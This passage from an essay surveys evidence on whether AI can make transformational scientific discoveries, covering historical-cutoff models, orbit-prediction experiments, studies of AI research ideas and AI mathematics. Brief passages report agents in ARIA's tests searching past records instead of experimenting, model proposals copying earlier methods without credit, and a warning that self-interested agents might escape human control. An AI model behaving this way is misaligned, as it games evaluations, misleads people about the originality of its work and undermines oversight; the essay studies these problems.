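Franceschelli and Musolesi build their account on this difference. From the functionalist perspective, observers judge whether the output is new, valuable and surprising. From the ontological perspective, they also consider the process, the surroundings and the producer. The two conclude that AI agents do fairly well by the functionalist standard but don't achieve transformational creativity. By the ontological standard, they argue, agents lack intrinsic motivation, continual learning, and intentions and personality of their own. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, similarly denies that the language models of 2023 were creative but says that AI "can certainly still create".

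In *Beyond Stochastic Parrots*, Moody (2025) discusses a proof that both a person and a program found. It shows that if sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, the angles at B and C are also equal. The proof compares triangle ABC with ACB, the same triangle with its corners read in the opposite order. AB matches AC, AC matches AB, and the angle at A is the same, so the two triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. The ancient mathematician Pappus found this proof, supposedly by imagining the triangle lifted off the page and turned over. An early geometry program also found it, although it had no information about three dimensions.

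### From a label to a prediction

The argument that AI will not transform a science because it is not creative assumes that only a producer that is creative in the demanding sense can reliably come up with transformational ideas. That assumption is a claim about how discovery works, and it needs its own evidence.

Moody's discussion suggests one version of this premise. Pappus understood his trick and could have used it elsewhere, while the program could not tell that the proof was interesting. Moody says something similar about Charles Goodyear, who discovered how to make rubber durable after accidentally dropping a mixture of rubber and sulphur on a hot surface. In Moody's view, Goodyear could not extend the result except by more luck, because he did not understand the chemistry.

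This version does predict that a producer without understanding will not repeat its successes. One can test this without first deciding whether a system is conscious, by giving it new problems and seeing whether it reuses what worked. Evolution is a well-known exception. It has no understanding or intentions, but it has produced eyes many times because selection keeps what works.

Consciousness could supply the premise only if it does something that discovery needs. For example, it might help a thinker combine scattered information. A system without consciousness should then do worse at tasks that require combining such information, unless it can do this in another way. If consciousness makes no difference to behaviour, as with Collins's zombies, we can't use its absence to predict what AI can discover.

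### Curiosity and the choice of questions

Brainard argues that creativity also requires curiosity, a motivation to gain knowledge or understanding. She compares two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a plan from a book, while the other starts with a vague idea and works it out as she builds. Brainard considers only the second creative, because that carpenter is exploring something she doesn't yet know.

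Curiosity is a better candidate than consciousness for a requirement of discovery, because it affects what a thinker investigates. Whether a machine can be curious depends on the definition. *A shared novelty seeking basis for creativity and curiosity* quotes a classic definition of curiosity as a kind of discomfort at lacking information, which a system without feelings could not have. Other definitions describe only a process of exploring to gain information, which a program can carry out.

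Reinforcement learning researchers have built simple versions of this process. In one common method,

reward = task reward + β × prediction error

where the prediction error measures how badly the agent predicted what it would see, and β sets how much surprise counts. The agent then seeks out what it does not expect. This can go wrong, because an agent may get stuck watching static on a television, which it can never predict. Rewarding improvement in its predictions works better, since nobody gets better at predicting random static. Franceschelli and Musolesi call such methods an approximate, synthetic version of intrinsic motivation. For predicting discoveries, what matters is whether the approximation leads the agent to good questions.

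Choosing questions may be the most important part of discovery. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld's remark that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution". They also say that language models' most creative outputs currently depend on careful prompting, which suggests that people still supply much of the originality.

An agent that waits for instructions can still be told to find a question worth asking. Human scientists often begin this way, when a supervisor or funding body points them towards a topic. The premise that AI cannot transform a science would then depend on AI choosing questions badly, and researchers can measure how well it chooses, as part of research taste, without knowing what the system feels.

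People may also want to keep the choice for themselves. In the debate that Binz presents, Botvinick and Gershman argue that humans should stay responsible for setting the direction of science. Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that an agent with its own interests might pursue questions useless to us, or escape human control. Developers therefore have a reason not to build such an agent even if they can.

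## Can models that know only old texts rediscover later science?

The safest way to test whether an AI system can have transformational ideas is to use discoveries whose importance is already clear, but current language models have read about them. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis suggested training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity. Several teams have since built models for this kind of knowledge-cutoff test, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), which draws on a feature in *Nature*.

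The cutoff year matters because training texts with a 1911 cutoff could include the equivalence principle, which Einstein published in 1907. To test Zahavy's claim about the leap itself, the texts would have to stop before 1907.

### The Einstein Test

The Einstein Test is a more detailed version of the same idea. Developers first submit the design of their system. A committee of experts then picks a past breakthrough and assembles what people knew before it. The system learns from this material alone, and testers direct it to the problems that scientists of the time were trying to solve. It can ask for experimental results, which a team of experts supplies if the experiment was possible at the time. The system passes if its answer is equivalent to or better than the historical discovery.

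Because the system can request experiments, it gets some experience of consequences. The rules also allow training in simulated physical worlds, so the test does not depend on text alone being enough.

The testers are supposed to avoid hinting at the answer, which is hard. One suggested task for special relativity is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. This task gives away a surprising conclusion of the theory, because nobody had measured time dilation in 1905. Einstein's theory predicted it, and physicists first confirmed it decades later.

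### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He described to the model phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and gave it the elevator thought experiment.

According to Zhang, the model mostly failed. It produced plausible physics in the language of its period, with little sign of understanding how the phenomena were related. Its best answer, on the photoelectric effect, was that light breaks up into many independent pulses.

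This sounds like Einstein's 1905 proposal that light consists of quanta, but it lacks the part that explains the effect. Einstein gave each quantum Planck's energy of hν, which is proportional to the light's frequency. If an electron needs energy W to escape from the metal, the fastest electrons leave with energy

E = hν − W

Brighter light contains more quanta, so it frees more electrons without making them faster. Higher-frequency light makes them faster. Neither effect follows from saying that light comes in pulses. Newton had defended a particle theory of light, and nineteenth-century books still discussed it, so the model may have been reviving an abandoned theory.

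Hla also made the test easier by giving the model the elevator scene. On Zahavy's account, Einstein made his leap by imagining that scene. The model had to draw the right conclusion from it, but didn't have to think of the scene itself.

### Talkie

The best-documented historical model is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie* as the largest they know of. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues repeat Hassabis's question about general relativity, but their first tests were easier.

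One test measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

In another test, they showed the model a few programs in Python, a programming language from decades after its cutoff, and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. Its correct answers were all single lines or small changes to an example. For one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

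Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It is a tiny step compared with a new theory of gravity, but the model did it in a language that none of its texts should have contained. They also report that historical models improve slowly but steadily at the task as their size increases.

### Keeping later knowledge out

Some later knowledge got into Talkie anyway. An earlier version with seven billion parameters could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed after becoming president in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter model knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when a file has the wrong date, or when a modern edition of an old book has a new introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but the filter missed some.

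Modern knowledge can also leak in after the initial training. To turn Talkie into a conversation partner, its developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Both Claude models were trained on texts that cover relativity. The developers acknowledge that this shaped Talkie's behaviour, and they hope to use historical models as graders in future.

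Telling a current model to ignore everything after 1911 would be much easier, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. A model could avoid mentioning Einstein and still favour the assumptions that turned out to be right.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to measure leakage, using questions about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest that the training data included later text. Wrong answers are evidence against leakage only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff, since otherwise it may just be bad at recalling events. But an average over thousands of events is a weak safeguard for a test about one discovery, because a single leaked footnote on Einstein could invalidate a test on relativity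 while barely changing the average.

### Why might a historical model fail?

Old text is scarce, and much of it is in bad condition. All text from 1930 had to be scanned from paper, and conventional software makes many mistakes when it turns scans into text. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts.

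They also trained a twin of Talkie on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie scored lower on average on standard tests. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two did similarly well on basic language and arithmetic. So part of Talkie's weakness comes from its text. Neither model has a body, so lacking one cannot explain the difference between them.

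More text would help, but the supply is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Less text is available from before 1911, and even less from before 1900.

Current models are far stronger than the historical models. Chang (2026), in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, describes a test of AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems that take an expert about a day each. OpenAI's Astra scored 49. When its answers differed from the experts', the experts repeatedly found small mistakes in their own calculations. Astra has far more parameters than the historical models, and it was trained on far more text, with much more reasoning training afterward. If a historical model cannot solve ordinary physics problems, its failure to find general relativity is almost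 no evidence about what such leaps require.

People usually fail this test too. Thousands of physicists in 1911 had bodies, colleagues and conscious lives, and nearly all of them failed to find general relativity. A model that also fails may lack what made Einstein exceptional, which may be something ordinary physicists also lack.

### From orbits to forces

Researchers can avoid the problems of old text by testing whether a model finds a law hidden in simulated data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with the step from Kepler to Newton. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a model to predict where the planets would go next, which it did almost perfectly. The model had the same basic design as a language model but only 109 million parameters, and it learned from coordinates instead of words.

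They then checked whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained the model further on examples of the correct force, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions for new cases. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. The same search found Newton's law when they applied it to the predictions of a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

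Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given for ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The models had certainly read Newton's law, so they failed to recognise where a known law applied, which is different from failing to invent one. All three are also much weaker than the models of late 2026.

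Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the small model failed for a much more ordinary reason than lacking a body. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the model had no information that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001. It had only partly learned the order by the end, so it could not accurately work out the distances that Newton's law depends on.

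Liu and colleagues gave a similar model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors during training so the model would learn to recover from its own mistakes. This model predicted orbits well, but by a method like Kepler's. When it received the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of an ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it received only the last two, the reverse was true.

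The reason is that over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

The two positions show the planet's speed and direction. Only its acceleration is missing, and gravity determines that from the planet's current position. A model given just two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the force, while a model given 100 can simply continue the curve.

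None of these changes gave the model anything like a body, but people who already knew Newton's laws chose them. Liu and colleagues also had to know about forces to look for them inside the model, because it never output a law. The version that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have kept Kepler's method and discarded Newton's. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the original study, suggests in Zhang that developers should also judge theories by their simplicity and how much they explain.

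Programs that search for laws directly can do better. *AI-Newton* (2025) presents one that builds its own concepts from a collection of experiments and combines them into general laws. The program rediscovered Newton's second law and the law of gravitation without any physics built in. People chose the experiments, though, and designed the program to look for concepts and symbolic laws. This limitation, much like BACON's, makes the result better evidence about exploration than about transformation.

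### Noticing an anomaly and explaining it

Elenchos, a test from July 2026, separates noticing that something is wrong from explaining it, two steps that Kuhn also kept apart. A model compares a formal system, such as a simple logical language for describing computations, with a copy whose rules may have been changed. It has to decide whether any rules have changed and, if so, which ones. Similarly, if a calculator gives 14 for (2 + 3) × 4, it is easy to notice that the answer should be 20. To explain the error, you have to guess that the calculator ignores brackets and works out 2 + 3 × 4.

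*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) found that language models often noticed a change but struggled to identify it. When several changes interacted, the models often found only some of them. More reasoning helped only a little, though this result is preliminary.

This supports Zahavy's view that language models are weak at abduction, but not his explanation for it. The rules of a formal system have nothing to do with physical sensation, so having a body would not obviously help. The results suggest that a historical model might detect the problem with Newton's gravity but be unable to identify which assumption to change.

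AInstein tests something closer to ordinary research. In an early version, Mishra and colleagues turned landmark discoveries into puzzles without technical terms to make recall harder. But a model trained on thousands of descriptions of a discovery may still recognise its structure.

The later version, *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025), uses 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine learning conference. A language model rewrote each abstract as a problem without its solution. Other models, whose training data ended before the conference's submission deadline, then proposed solutions. An AI judge rated more than 70% of the proposals as feasible and complete, but fewer than 19% closely matched the published method.

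Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence of real problem-solving, and it does suggest that the models were not just recalling the papers. But a low match rate is hard to interpret, because a research problem can have many good solutions and a model might apply another method it already knows. Nobody tested whether the proposed methods worked. More relevant here, the models handled familiar methods well but failed when the solution depended on an analogy with another field. In Farmer's lensing example, a newer model made such a connection, though it had web search and a person's advice on where to look.

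Researchers can test much stronger models by using recent discoveries. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, has proposed using a recent equivalent of special relativity that is not yet in a model's training data. Such a discovery is hard to find because it can take years to establish that an idea has transformed a field, and by then the training data of new models includes it.

### What would success show?

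If a model with no body, trained only on pre-1907 texts, proposed the equivalence principle, that would refute the claim that this leap requires present or past bodily experience. Inherited experience would have been enough. But several kinds of hidden help could produce the same result.

Leaked text can give away part of the answer, and so can the choice of facts in the prompt. Suppose that physics in 1906 contained 1,000 facts that might have been worth explaining, and that a tester who knows the answer mentions the three that matter. There are about 166 million ways to choose three facts from 1,000, so the tester may have made much of the discovery by choosing them. Einstein had to decide for himself that the equality of inertial and gravitational mass was important.

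Hindsight also affects how people read the answers. If a model writes hundreds of them, someone who knows about light quanta will notice the one about pulses. A reader in 1900 would have had no reason to prefer it. The process is therefore generate and test, and a modern physicist does the testing. In a fairer test, the model would choose its own best answer and derive a consequence that someone could check.

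A model that succeeded fairly would still have done only part of what Einstein did. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that a paradigm-shifting discovery in physics also requires finding the right questions and pursuing risky hypotheses long enough to test them. Einstein kept the equivalence principle for eight years while his theories around it failed. A good answer to a single prompt cannot show that a model would persist like this.

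### A comparison that could separate the causes

A better experiment would train a family of historical models that differ in one respect at a time. Each explanation for failure predicts that a different change will help:

| Possible cause of failure | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| Too little text, or too small a model | Larger models with more and cleaner text from before the cutoff |
| Too little later training | Reinforcement learning on problems that people had solved by the cutoff |
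| No experience of consequences | Letting the model run experiments and learn from the results |
| No body | Data from a robot that moves and handles objects |

The robot's data would have to be free of modern physics. Ordinary video would be unsuitable because it includes footage of astronauts floating in orbit. Data from a robot that lifts and drops blocks in an empty room would be safer.

All the models should first take an ordinary physics exam from the period, so that researchers can compare models of similar ability. They should then attempt several discoveries, including the equivalence principle and, for contrast, Planck's energy units, which he seems to have reached without bodily imagery. If Zahavy is right, the robot's data should help much more with the equivalence principle than with Planck's idea. If the data help equally with both, the model may just have benefited from more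 training. If larger text-only models begin to succeed at both, a body is not necessary.

The test should also include cases where the radical answer was wrong, because a model that always proposes replacing the accepted theory would do well on relativity. It would do badly on the oddities in the orbit of Uranus, which astronomers explained in 1846 by finding a new planet, Neptune, without replacing Newton's theory.

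Scientists of the time could supply the prompts. In a 1900 lecture, Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over physics, one about the Earth's motion through the ether and the other about how energy is shared among the parts of a molecule. He did not know that relativity and quantum theory would help clear them up. Using this lecture still involves some hindsight, since people remember it because he chose so well. Using many lists of open problems from the time, including forgotten ones, would reduce that hindsight.

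Historical models may remain too weak for the full comparison, but researchers can already run part of it with leading models in invented worlds. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, has AI agents experiment in simulated worlds whose hidden rules cannot be learned from training text. Researchers could give some agents only written descriptions of a world and let others act in it. They would still have to guard against leaks, because in ARIA's early runs, agents that could see records of previous attempts sometimes searched them for the rules instead of doing new experiments.

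## How new are the research ideas that language models propose?

Researchers can ask current models for new research ideas and have experts compare those ideas with ones from human scientists, instead of testing the models on past discoveries.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison of research ideas from experts and a language model. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one project proposal each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, such as reducing bias or factual errors in language models. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing whether each idea came from a person or the agent.

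For novelty, the reviewers gave the agent's ideas an average score of 5.64 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant, but the scores overlapped a lot. If each group's scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen review of an agent's idea would give a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen review of a human idea only about 62% of the time. Scores for feasibility and overall quality did not differ significantly.

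The human ideas were not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. Transformational ideas are rare, so a comparison of typical ideas is weak evidence of whether people or models would produce more of them. The proposals also had to be small enough for someone to carry out within months, which ruled out most ideas that would overturn a field's assumptions.

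Reviewers also often disagreed with each other. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and checked whether the groups agreed on which ideas ranked at the top and bottom. The groups agreed 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them a human's idea or a model's idea. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and then each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing whether the idea came from a human or a model.

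| Average score out of 10 | 19 human ideas: before → after | 24 model ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The model ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly more and ended lower on all four. With only 43 ideas, the final differences are not significant when each idea counts once, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

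The drop in novelty is odd, because running an experiment doesn't change how an idea relates to earlier work. The later reviewers were different people and had a paper and code to look at, so some of the early novelty scores probably reflected how the proposals read. The model's proposals in the 2024 study were about 30% longer than the human ones. Its reviewers also gave little weight to whether an idea was practical, since their overall scores barely correlated with their feasibility scores.

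### Unacknowledged copying

Reviewers can also mistake an old idea for a new one if they don't know the original. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 research documents written by language models. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point). A score of 4 meant the model had taken much of its method from two or three papers without credit.

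They gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or a 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24% of all the documents. Two of the 12 were among the four example proposals that Si and colleagues had published from their 2024 study.

The agent that wrote most of the documents already included an automatic check for similar papers, but the check removes only about 1% of proposals. So a model can repeat someone's method in new words, and both its own search and a reviewer can miss the overlap.

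The 24% figure combines two problems. In seven of the confirmed cases, the proposal matched an earlier method point by point, so it contained no new method. The other five mixed methods from several papers, which could still be combinational novelty if nobody had mixed them before, although the model should have credited its sources. All 50 documents came from models, so the study doesn't measure how often experts would find the same problems in human proposals if they looked as hard.

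### The survey of 6,749 scientists

Both of Si and colleagues' studies covered one corner of computer science. The largest evaluation so far covers biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to judge model ideas about the questions in their own recent papers. It worked like this:

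1. They collected 121,640 papers posted online after 2023.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the puzzle behind each paper, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses.
3. They removed background text that came too close to stating those hypotheses.
4. They gave the puzzle and background to 26 language models and asked for new hypotheses.
5. They sent the paper's author five of the most distinct answers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 9, for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

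In one example, the puzzle is why loans to groups, whose members are all responsible if one fails to pay, have higher repayment rates than loans to similar individuals. The human hypothesis is that group members watch and pressure each other.

About 6% of the invited scientists took part. Of the 6,749 participants, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings. They resembled the other invited scientists in age, productivity, citations and past use of AI, but may have differed in ways Bao and colleagues couldn't measure, such as their opinion of AI.

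#### Variety

Bao and colleagues measured how varied the hypotheses were by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Ordinary chat models produced very similar hypotheses, even when the models came from different companies. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced more varied ones.

The title's claim that AI lacks the imagination to diverge is stronger than this evidence supports. Bao and colleagues say they can draw no robust conclusion about whether reasoning models or people produce the wider range. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger.

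#### Hypotheses that something has no effect

A null hypothesis states that there is no effect or relationship. For the loans, it might be that shared responsibility has no effect by itself and that something else about these lenders explains the higher repayment. Scientists rarely proposed null hypotheses in their papers, but each of the 26 models did so even less often, including two research agents that could search the web.

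A shortage of null hypotheses could matter for transformation because scientists sometimes have to give up an expected effect before they look for a new theory. Kelvin's cloud about the ether, for example, came from an experiment that failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. But most null hypotheses leave a field's assumptions alone, and many transformational ideas, including Kekulé's ring, are positive claims. The shortage is therefore weak evidence about transformation.

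The instructions may have caused part of the shortage, because they specified "publishable" hypotheses and journals are much less likely to publish null results. The models weren't asked for null hypotheses, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do if they were.

#### Scientists preferred ideas like their own

When two ideas had the same ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, scientists were more willing to adopt the one that was closer to their own hypothesis. They also cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than about whether it was new. An extra point for probability raised willingness to adopt by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for novelty. Scientists would therefore be slightly less willing to adopt an idea that was two points more novel but one point less probable (2 × 0.12 − 0.31 = −0.07).

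Authors know their own puzzle better than almost anyone, but they have usually settled on an answer before they see the model's. A transformational idea would probably differ from that answer and seem improbable to anyone who still held the old assumptions, so it might score high for novelty and low for adoption. Some of the models' ideas could therefore be transformational even if scientists don't want to adopt them.

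### Connecting ideas and replacing them

Novelty ratings also don't measure what kind of change an idea makes. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) studied this directly in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They took 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier papers that probably inspired each one. Nine models received the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers and proposed a new project. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the human and model ideas by type.

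About 12% of the human ideas were meant to connect separate lines of research, compared with between 47% and 64% of the ideas from each model. People more often proposed replacing something. When Chen and colleagues summarised each idea in one sentence, "replace" was the main verb for 9.1% of the human ideas and 0.9% of the ideas from the two models they analysed this way.

In Boden's terms, connecting separate lines of research is mostly combinational creativity. Replacing an existing element is closer to transformational creativity, but that element is usually a component of a method rather than an axiom of a field.

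The task itself probably encouraged connections. When a model sees a handful of abstracts and has to find a gap across them, joining them together is an obvious answer. The human authors had also read other papers, run failed experiments and talked to colleagues. But rewording the instructions didn't remove the pattern, and neither did giving two of the models summaries of the full papers.

Chen and colleagues also found that extra reasoning narrowed the range of ideas. Turning on thinking mode raised the share of ideas about making connections from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

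This result and the survey's finding that reasoning models were more varied can both be true, because the two teams measured different things. Bao and colleagues compared the meanings of hypotheses from different models, while Chen and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model and counted types of idea. For example, hypotheses connecting genes to sleep, soil to climate and debt to diet have very different meanings but are all the same type of idea.

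### Pickles, cars and distant analogies

If models connect things so readily, they might be good at connecting things that are very different. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, asked 140 people and seven models to invent features for everyday products. Some had to borrow from a random source, such as a cactus or an octopus, while others started from a user need. Members of the public then rated the ideas from 1 to 5.

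The models' ideas were more original than the humans' on average. Random sources raised the humans' average originality score from 2.57 to 2.93, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 3.83 with random sources. Across all the models, random sources gave no significant benefit, but the two best models did benefit when the source was very different from the product.

One of the authors also scored all the ideas by hand and found that people mostly copied how the source looked, while models mostly copied how it worked. For a car based on a pickle, many people suggested bumpy green paint, and a model suggested tiny capsules of brine that would seal scratches. For a backpack based on a cactus, people suggested thorns to deter thieves, and models suggested spines that collect drinking water from the air.

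Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because people have seen, held and tasted pickles, whereas models have learned about them mainly from text describing what they are for and how they are made. They cite evidence that adults blind from birth list fewer visual features of objects and more facts about their use. If this explanation is right, bodily experience can make it harder to find a useful analogy, because people think first of what the object looks like. Zahavy, writing about Einstein, argued that bodily experience supplies ideas that text cannot. Both could be true, since the feeling of falling may help in physics even if the colour of a pickle doesn't help in car design.

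The difference also depended on the prompt. When the researchers told models to answer like an artist who notices how things look, the models proposed pickle-green cars too.

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The 35 models and 75 people had to find links between unrelated things and use some of those links to invent new concepts. For example, Claude Fable 5 compared a mattress to a blue whale, because dust mites live on the mattress's cover and barnacles live on the whale's skin. A vacuum cleaner removes the mites, so the model proposed a drone that removes the barnacles.

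Nearly every model scored higher than people. But about one in five of the models' invented concepts shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same task. Answers collected from several leading models may therefore contain far fewer distinct ideas than the number of answers suggests.

These tests suggest that current models are better than most people at combinational novelty, at least in short tasks. The tests involved products and word puzzles rather than scientific theories, and none required anyone to give up an assumption.

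### More papers on fewer topics

If many scientists use similar tools, science as a whole could become narrower even while each scientist does better. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this narrowing in 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.85 times as many citations as those who didn't, according to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

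The article's accepted manuscript describes AI-assisted work as moving towards the areas with the most data. Suppose ten laboratories each study a different protein, and then an AI method appears that works only for the two proteins with the most data. If all ten switch to those two, each may publish faster and get more citations, but none of them will study the other eight.

This is weak evidence about the ideas that language models propose. Physics World reports that the papers date from 1980 to 2025, so most of the AI in them is older than ChatGPT and was used for tasks such as analysing data. Scientists who adopt AI may also have been more productive to begin with.

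*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026), by contrast, finds that individual papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, especially when researchers adapt the AI to their own field. Both results can be true. In the protein example, all ten laboratories might publish something new about the same two proteins.

Bao and colleagues searched about 39 million papers from medicine and social science for effects of language models. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing fits an effect of language models, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

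If science becomes narrower, it could have fewer transformations, because researchers would have fewer chances to run into anomalies in neglected areas. It could also have more, if Kuhn was right that focused research is good at exposing anomalies. Counting topics cannot show which effect is larger.

### Missing experience, or training and prompts?

None of these studies compared ideas from models given different amounts of experience, so the evidence about causes is indirect. Much of it points to how people train and use the models.

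The pickle-green cars show that prompts matter in some cases, but the way a system finds its source material matters too. Shahhosseini and colleagues describe a system that arranges earlier research as a network of linked ideas. It scored 3.83 for novelty, compared with 2.44 for ordinary prompting. They also report that better retrieval of related papers often makes a model's output less varied, because the output stays too close to those papers.

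Drawing more samples helps less as a model starts to repeat itself. Si and colleagues' agent wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct, even though its prompt listed the earlier titles and told it not to repeat them. Each new batch contained fewer new ideas than the last. This repetition limits generate-and-test methods, which need variety as well as volume.

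Training can also teach a model some of what experts value. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' ratings. In 69% of new pairs of biology ideas, it picked the one that the scientist had rated more novel, while existing models did about as well as guessing. The trained model learned this part of research taste from recorded judgements, without working in a laboratory. But it learned what scientists value now, and a transformation may change what they value.

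The fall in the effectiveness scores is the best evidence that the model lacked relevant experience. Reviewers expected the model's ideas to work well, but most didn't, while the human ideas performed about as well as expected. The agent had read papers but had not run any experiments. Most of the human writers had not tested their ideas either, but they had run similar experiments before and probably had a better sense of what tends to fail.

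The agent here lacked experience of consequences, or perhaps practitioner experience, rather than a body. Researchers could test this by letting an agent run pilot experiments before it submits a proposal. If its ideas then kept their scores, trial and error in software would be enough to fix this weakness, at least in a field where experiments run on computers.

Bao and colleagues give a related explanation for the shortage of null hypotheses. Much of what scientists know about what doesn't work stays in abandoned notebooks, rejected grant applications and laboratory conversations, so it never reaches the training data. If so, the models lack inherited experience, and better records could supply it. A laboratory could train a model on its own failed experiments and see whether it proposes more null hypotheses and fewer ideas that fail.

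## How new are the mathematical results that AI has produced?

Mathematics avoids some of the problems with expert ratings, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what reviewers think of it. In 2026 AI systems settled several open questions that mathematicians had failed to resolve for decades. Many of the proofs are in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called a kernel checks every step. This check establishes that a theorem is true, but it doesn't show how new the ideas in the proof are, since a hard theorem can follow from a clever use of familiar ideas.

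### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of 100 points has 99 such pairs, and a ten-by-ten grid has 180. Erdős did better with large grids by shrinking them until one unit matched a distance that occurs in many directions. A point deep inside a grid has four others one grid spacing away but twelve others five spacings away, because 3² + 4² = 5². He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so the maximum number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than n.

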